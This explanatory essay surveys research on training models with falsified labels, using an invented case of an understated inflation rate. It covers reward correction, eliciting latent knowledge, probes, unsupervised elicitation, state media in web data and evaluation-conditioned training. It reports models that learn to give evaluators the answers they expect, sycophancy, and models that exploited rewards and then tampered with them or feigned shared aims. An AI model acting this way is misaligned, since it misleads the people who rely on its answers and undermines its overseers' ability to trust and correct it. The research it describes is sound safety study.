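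The correction can help more when an agent is trained on all three systems, because the judge's error rates differ between them, but it added only 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points in that case. Sumyk and Kosovan give no margins of error. They warn that the judge's error rates may vary between tasks and may change during training, as the agent reaches screens it rarely reached before.

Zhu and Kang tested a related correction and supplied it with the true error rates, which should have helped it. When half the answers in the key were wrong, it did not consistently beat ordinary training, and neither did four other methods meant to make training more robust or stable. All five performed 3.1 to 7.3 per cent worse than ordinary training on a correct key.

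The falsified yes-or-no key shows why average error rates are not enough. With *e0* at 0.10 and *J* at 0.8, the corrected reward is 1.125 for an answer that matches the key and −0.125 for one that doesn't. On a question with a false key, the correction therefore widens the false answer's advantage over the true one from 1 to 1.25. Right answers get the correct average reward across the whole set, but the model can learn a different answer to each question. Correcting the reward on every question would require a separate *J* for each one, and a developer who knew which questions had a *J* of −1 could correct the key instead.

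### Filtering, relabelling and leaving questions out

A common way to filter out suspect labels is to keep the examples with a small *loss*, a measure of how badly a model's output fits the label. Yang and colleagues tried this with half the labels wrong and active, and the average score on their mathematics tests fell from 35.5 to 18.1, below that of the untrained model. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that all the answers to a question earned the same reward, so the filter kept questions from which the model could learn little. A filter that favours labels that match the model's output would also keep any falsehoods the model had already learned.

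The paper's own method replaces a label with the model's most common answer to the question if that answer has become more frequent during training and was usually the most common one in earlier rounds. In the same test, it raised the score from 35.5 to 41.9, and more than 90 per cent of the answers it selected were right. However, the paper's theory assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the false one. This assumption fails if the model has memorised a falsified source. Its most common answer is then the official falsehood, and the method could replace a true label that someone had checked with that falsehood.

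Correcting the answer key has worked better than correcting the reward. When Zhu and Kang corrected the examples, the database models improved by 5.7 to 12.1 per cent, while the reward correction gave no consistent gain on the same data. But their checkers could work out the right query from the question and the database. To correct a falsified statistic, a checker needs evidence from outside the source.

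If there is no such evidence, the developer can leave the question out of training, which may reduce the model's improvement only slightly. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models trained on 8 mathematics problems improved about as much as those trained on 2,048, although Llama models needed at least 512 to make real progress.

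## What a model learns from false labels

A model trained on falsified labels can learn either to report what is true or to predict what the source of the labels will say. Both give the same answers wherever the source is accurate, so a developer may not notice which one the model has learned.

Suppose a developer trains a model to work out annual inflation from supermarket prices and uses official rates as the labels. The training set has 100 questions about each of ten countries. Nine of the statistics offices publish accurate figures. The tenth publishes 40 per cent of the true rate, roughly as Argentina did, so if prices rise by 20 per cent, the label is 8 per cent. A model that reports the true rate will match 900 of the 1,000 labels, while one that predicts the official rate will match all 1,000, so training favours predicting the official rate.

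The developer then asks two questions about the tenth country. The table includes a third model, which was trained on the official figures but not on any price data.

| Question | Model that reports what prices did | Model that predicts the label | Model that has seen only official figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What rate did the statistics office publish? | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| By how much did prices rise? | 20% | 8% | 8% |

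All three models answer the first question correctly. On the second, two give the same false answer, 8 per cent, for different reasons. The model that predicts the label has the price data and could have answered 20 per cent if training had not rewarded it for answering 8. The model that has only official figures cannot give the correct answer, however the question is worded.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

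In 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a model to report what it knows when the people asking can't check the answer. A fact is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), formalizes the problem and proves limits on what training can achieve.

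In one framework, an answer is *truthful* if it matches the true value and *honest* if it is the value the model considers most probable, given what it can observe. A football referee whose assistants are 99 per cent accurate is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their rare mistakes. So is a referee who overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes his assistants have taken bribes. If a model is capable enough and has enough information to identify the truth, its honest answers are also truthful, so rewarding true answers seems like a good way to teach honesty.

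The model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches an evaluator's best guess and 0 if it doesn't. An *evaluation simulator* is a model that gives the evaluator's best guess whether or not it is true. A model is *robustly capable* if it always gives the answer with the highest expected reward, however circumstances change. An evaluator's mistake is *learnable* if, given what the model can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator.

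Suppose the question is whether prices rose by more than 15 per cent, and the model's evidence puts the probability of "yes" at 90 per cent. If the evaluator gets 20 per cent of answers wrong at random, the probability that the evaluator says "yes" is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

so the honest answer still earns the most. Now suppose the evaluator copies a statistics office that conceals 70 per cent of true "yes" cases and never invents one. The probability of a recorded "yes" falls to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the model does better to answer "no". Youden's index for this source is 0.3, so labels can be informative overall and still reward dishonesty.

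Part of the proof is true almost by definition, because an agent that maximises its agreement with the evaluator will agree with the evaluator. The more surprising part is that the agent also has the right answer, even when it repeats a false figure. This part rests on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent can perform this well in changing circumstances only if it has an accurate model of how the world works.

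Removing the false labels doesn't guarantee an honest model either. If the developer drops the tenth country from the training set, a model that reports what prices did and a model that predicts official rates will both match all 900 remaining labels. A second theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and if the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that do perfectly in training over the others. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome. The developer could find out which model it had only by asking about the tenth country and comparing the answer with independent price data.

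Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem because they reward a forecaster for honesty only on questions that someone will later score. The developer needs the model to stay honest when no reward will follow.

### What the theorems leave open

Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so a question means the same thing to both. They also assume that the model makes no mistakes about what it observes. The theorem on learnable mistakes further requires that the model's answer affect only its reward. An inflation forecast that led a central bank to change interest rates would break this condition.

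Real models are not robustly capable, so they may fail to learn an evaluator's mistakes even when the mistakes follow a pattern. Training methods also favour some solutions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. This tendency favours honesty if "report what prices did" is simpler than "predict what each office will publish", but copying an official table is also a simple rule, so the same tendency could lead a model to learn that instead.

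The theorems cover training that depends only on what a model does. A method that inspects the model's internal activity could distinguish two models that give identical answers. The developer can also reword the question to ask what rate the office published, which makes 8 per cent the correct label. But the developer then has no labels for how prices actually changed, and has to hope that the model will answer questions about that honestly without being trained on them.

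### When students correct their teachers

A model trained on imperfect labels can outperform the source of those labels. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on the answers of weaker ones, a method called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts how their GPT-4-level student, trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

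Researchers have offered several explanations for how a student model can outperform the teacher that labelled its training data. The student may have greater capacity than the teacher, its training may discourage it from fitting every label, or training may stop before it learns the teacher's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed simple image-recognition networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training but could get worse if training went on too long. A developer who has only the teacher's labels can't easily tell when to stop, because the student's agreement with those labels can keep rising while it learns the errors.

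*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the student's expected advantage over its teacher depends on how much it disagrees with the teacher. A student that reproduces every label also reproduces the teacher's errors, so it gains nothing. Disagreement helps only when the student is right. In the 2023 study, Harris and colleagues report that students recovered more of the gap if they first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. A student may therefore correct its teacher when it already represents the right answer clearly. If its training data repeated a falsified official inflation figure many times, it will represent the false answer clearly instead.

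A less accurate source of labels can produce a more accurate model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a developer should choose sources by which of their errors the model will learn. Suppose one statistics office always publishes a rate two points too low, and another is off by four points, up or down at random. The first office's figures are closer to the truth, but a model that learns a single fixed adjustment from price data to published rates will learn the whole two-point error from them. If it trains on 100 of the second office's figures instead, the random errors mostly cancel, and the model will typically be off by only 4/√100, or 0.4 points.

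*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a remedy for systematic errors in a teacher's labels, such as those that arise when the teacher relies on a demographic characteristic that happens to correlate with the right answer. The student is trained a second time on the examples about which it is most confident. This would reinforce the error if the student were confident in a false official figure.

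### Consistent falsehoods

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests how the pattern of errors in training data affects what a model learns. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in another the wrong solutions to a given type of problem all used the same false rule.

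He then measured the probability the model gave the right solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one the error program could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent. A more common measure compares the right solution with only one wrong solution, which can make a model look better than it is. If ten wrong solutions share half the probability equally, each gets 5 per cent, so the right solution is ten times as probable as any one of them. Krestnikov withdrew several conclusions from an earlier version of the paper because they depended on this measure.

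The results for models with 86 million parameters were:

| Errors in the training data | Share of probability on the right solution | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| One false rule for each type of problem | 48.8% | 35.5% |

The models dropped some of the random errors but kept the false rule. The small shortfall below 50 per cent comes mostly from solution length. The gap in problems solved arises partly because random errors split the votes against the right answer. Models preferred the consistent falsehood in 72 per cent of comparisons when false solutions to a problem outnumbered true ones by three to two, and in 90 per cent when the ratio was four to one.

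In a further test on models with up to 3 billion parameters, the false answer depended on a digit visible in the problem, so the model could learn to predict it. The right solution's share fell to 43 to 45 per cent, compared with 55 to 57 per cent when the errors were random. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models had moved towards the false answers or only become less confident in the true one. In one exception, the right answer kept a small lead when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution.

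These are very small models, and he makes no claims about commercial ones, but the distinction also applies to official figures. Reporting inflation at about a third of its actual rate, as Argentina seems to have done, is the kind of consistent rule that the models failed to reject. If an official invented a different excuse for each month's figure, the pattern would be harder to learn.

### Models that learn both answers

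A model can learn a source's errors and still be able to answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, a sum counted as correct for Bob only if its first digit was one too high, so a model would reject 34 + 25 = 59 and accept 34 + 25 = 69.

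The researchers then examined the models' internal activity as the models answered Bob's questions. Using the correct answers as a guide, they could read the truth from that activity almost as well as they could on Alice's questions. The models still represented the correct answer internally when they gave a different one.

The experiment favoured this outcome because training under Alice's name supplied the correct labels. Without them, a model trained on a falsified source can keep the truth only if it learned it elsewhere, for example from price data, news reports or an independent index.

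### Which sources a model trusts

A model that has read several conflicting figures could correct a falsified one by giving less weight to unreliable sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raised the possibility that models learn to do this, but more recent tests of finished models are discouraging.

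In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. They then told each model that a named news site had given a particular figure, and asked again. The site's figure was either correct or a third, half, two or three times the true value. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how media researchers had rated their reliability. A sensible model would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one.

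Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models performed close to chance on this test. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at judging sources. Models also used outside information best on the subjects where their first answers were already the most accurate. Some simple instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the source before answering.

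The test used single statements in a conversation, so it doesn't show how a model weighs sources during training. The answers to some of its questions also rely on World Bank data, which the Bank sometimes revises heavily. Neither problem explains why larger and newer models were no better at judging sources.

Models may learn more about how reliable sources are than they use in their answers. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguish between misjudging a source and judging it correctly but not acting on that judgement. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process images and text associate news brands with different levels of credibility, although it covers only eight outlets and treats one contested set of ratings as the standard. A model could therefore describe Argentina's statistics office as unreliable in one answer and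 repeat the office's inflation figure in the next.

### State media in the training data

Before any training on an answer key, language models learn to predict the next word in huge collections of web pages, so whatever a page contains serves as the label. Governments that control their media can therefore influence a model without knowing who will train it.

Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) summarises a study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues. They compared Chinese state-scripted news with a widely used open collection of web text and found that the collection contained 41 times as much of this news as Chinese-language Wikipedia articles. Models also reproduced distinctive phrases from the news. When the researchers trained an open model further on state-scripted news, its answers became more favourable to the government than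 after training on other Chinese text.

Much of the influence comes from repetition, which also made models prefer a consistent falsehood in Krestnikov's experiments. Newspapers, apps and ordinary websites copy the same wording until it no longer looks like an official statement. The copies omit the source's name too, so even a model that had learned to distrust state media would have trouble recognising its wording.

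For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from two large training datasets. They separated outlets under government editorial control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The share of English-language state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The classification dates from 2025 and some outlets have changed status, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33 to 82 per cent.

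The last part of this rise came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web pages, not from an increase in propaganda. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025. The share was much larger in languages with little text online, at 17.8 per cent for Uyghur and 7.8 per cent for Belarusian. More than half of the state media pages in both languages came from controlled outlets.

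A government-controlled outlet may report a football score accurately, but it is least reliable on subjects where the government has something to gain. Li and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes and gave them articles from a country's state media to consult. The models' answers moved towards that country's claims.

Developers can filter out some of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text, partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views on certain topics. Filtering removes a one-sided source but doesn't supply the missing evidence. If a government has also stopped independent economists from publishing, filtering out its inflation figures may leave the model with no figures.

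### Whether dishonesty spreads to other tasks

Training a model to give false answers about inflation may also affect its other behavior. Harris and colleagues cite research in which models that had learned simple ways to exploit their rewards went on to more serious misconduct, tampering with the reward itself in one study and pretending to share their developers' aims in another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which training on human feedback made models more convincing but not more accurate.

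These findings concern models that exploited a flawed reward, and they may not apply to falsified labels. If a model has seen only official figures, 8 per cent is the answer its evidence supports, so training has not taught it to be dishonest. The risk is greater for a model that has the price data, because training rewards it for giving an answer that its own evidence contradicts. That model might learn something specific to one country's statistics office or a general habit of giving evaluators the answers they expect, and its training score would be the same either way.

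### Reading the truth from internal activity

When a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether a statement is true. Developers train it on statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to statements they can't check.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's questions the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either. This is the same ambiguity as in the second theorem. Encouragingly, most probes in the models' middle layers still followed the correct answer when the models gave Bob's false one.

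The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest, and the best type recovered 75 per cent. The gap in that test ran from a 0.53 to a 0.87 chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one. Recovering 75 per cent of it gives a chance of about 0.79, which is useful but leaves many errors.

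Those probes needed some true labels. *Contrast-consistent search*, a method from 2022, tries to do without them. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and trains it to be both consistent and confident. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two, the quantity to minimise is

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

A probe that assigns 95 per cent to "prices rose by more than 15 per cent" and 5 per cent to its negation scores 0 + 0.05² = 0.0025. A probe that follows the official figures assigns 5 and 95 per cent and gets the same score. The method searches for any property that a statement and its negation can't share, such as "the government would agree with this". When Mallen and colleagues trained these probes on a mixture of Alice's and Bob's questions, the probes recovered only 15 per cent of the gap on Bob's hardest questions.

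### Labels from the model itself

In *unsupervised elicitation*, a model produces its own labels and developers then train it on them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels with the highest value of

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and resolves any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". It keeps changes that raise the score and some that lower it, though it keeps fewer of the latter as the search goes on.

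Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for questions about school arithmetic and common misconceptions. The method also identified the sex of a blog's author with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for human annotators. The researchers used a version of it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better in chat and safety but worse in mathematics and coding.

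The method can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by asking for the better of two poems while secretly counting a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. Official statistics could cause a less obvious failure. A set of labels that marks every official figure as true contains no contradictions, and the model can easily predict each label from the others. If the official version is more prominent in the model than the evidence against it, the method will choose the official version and give it a high score.

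Canavan and colleagues found failures of this kind in February 2026, when they tested a range of unsupervised methods and probes, along with probes trained on easy questions with known answers. One of their datasets contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When they asked for accuracy, almost every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The one exception combined many probes, but it didn't do reliably well on the other tests.

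Prominent distractions also did more harm than minor ones. The task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to an arithmetic problem. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of them, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports two further tests that resemble problems falsified data would cause. In one, 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were harmless computer commands, and the methods had to recognise malicious ones. Most did badly, which suggests they would also struggle to find a few false figures in a mostly honest collection. The other test mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the arithmetic,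 and one ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

No method was reliable across all the tests. The researchers used only two sizes of one model family, Llama 3.1, and didn't test weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the model itself. They warn that a failure may go unnoticed when nobody has correct labels, which is when these methods are most useful.

### Telling the model who is grading

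In *evaluation-conditioned training*, the developer keeps the flawed feedback but describes the evaluator in each training prompt. Once the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. The developer hopes the model will learn how answers depend on the evaluator and then work out what a better evaluator would reward.

Harris and colleagues first tried this with political writing. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on articles labelled as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative, none of them neutral. They then asked for answers under the new label "unbiased". An AI judge rated 64.8 per cent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after ordinary training on the same articles. Random labels gave 49.4 per cent, so the improvement came from the meaning of the labels, not the longer prompt.

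The original model, with no extra training, scored 82.0 per cent. Training on the slanted articles lowered its score by 32 points, and describing the evaluator recovered 15 of them. In this case, leaving out the biased data would have worked better than correcting for it. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the ratings.

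The second experiment concerned sycophancy. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was right. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for disagreeing and *s* for agreeing, where *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5, so flattery earned a higher reward than honesty when *s* was above 1. The prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In deployment, it described an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement, a case the model had never seen in training.

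On average, false agreement fell from 47.9 per cent with ordinary training to 21.6 per cent, and accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond to the description, but it remained sycophantic in the other three. If those three agreed with about 45 per cent of wrong answers, the other six would have averaged about 10 per cent.

The test was also easier than learning from a source that always lies. Whenever *s* was below 1, the honest answer earned a higher reward, so the model had direct evidence that some evaluators prefer the truth. It only had to extend that pattern to a stricter evaluator.

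For the inflation model, the developer could similarly name the source in every training question. "According to the tenth country's statistics office" would be paired with 8 per cent, and "according to an independent survey of shop prices" with 20 per cent wherever such a survey exists. The developer could then ask for the survey's figure for a year without a survey. A successful model would work it out from the price data. But if a third of training runs fail, as they did in the sycophancy experiment, the developer needs some years with a known true rate to tell which models have learned to answer honestly.
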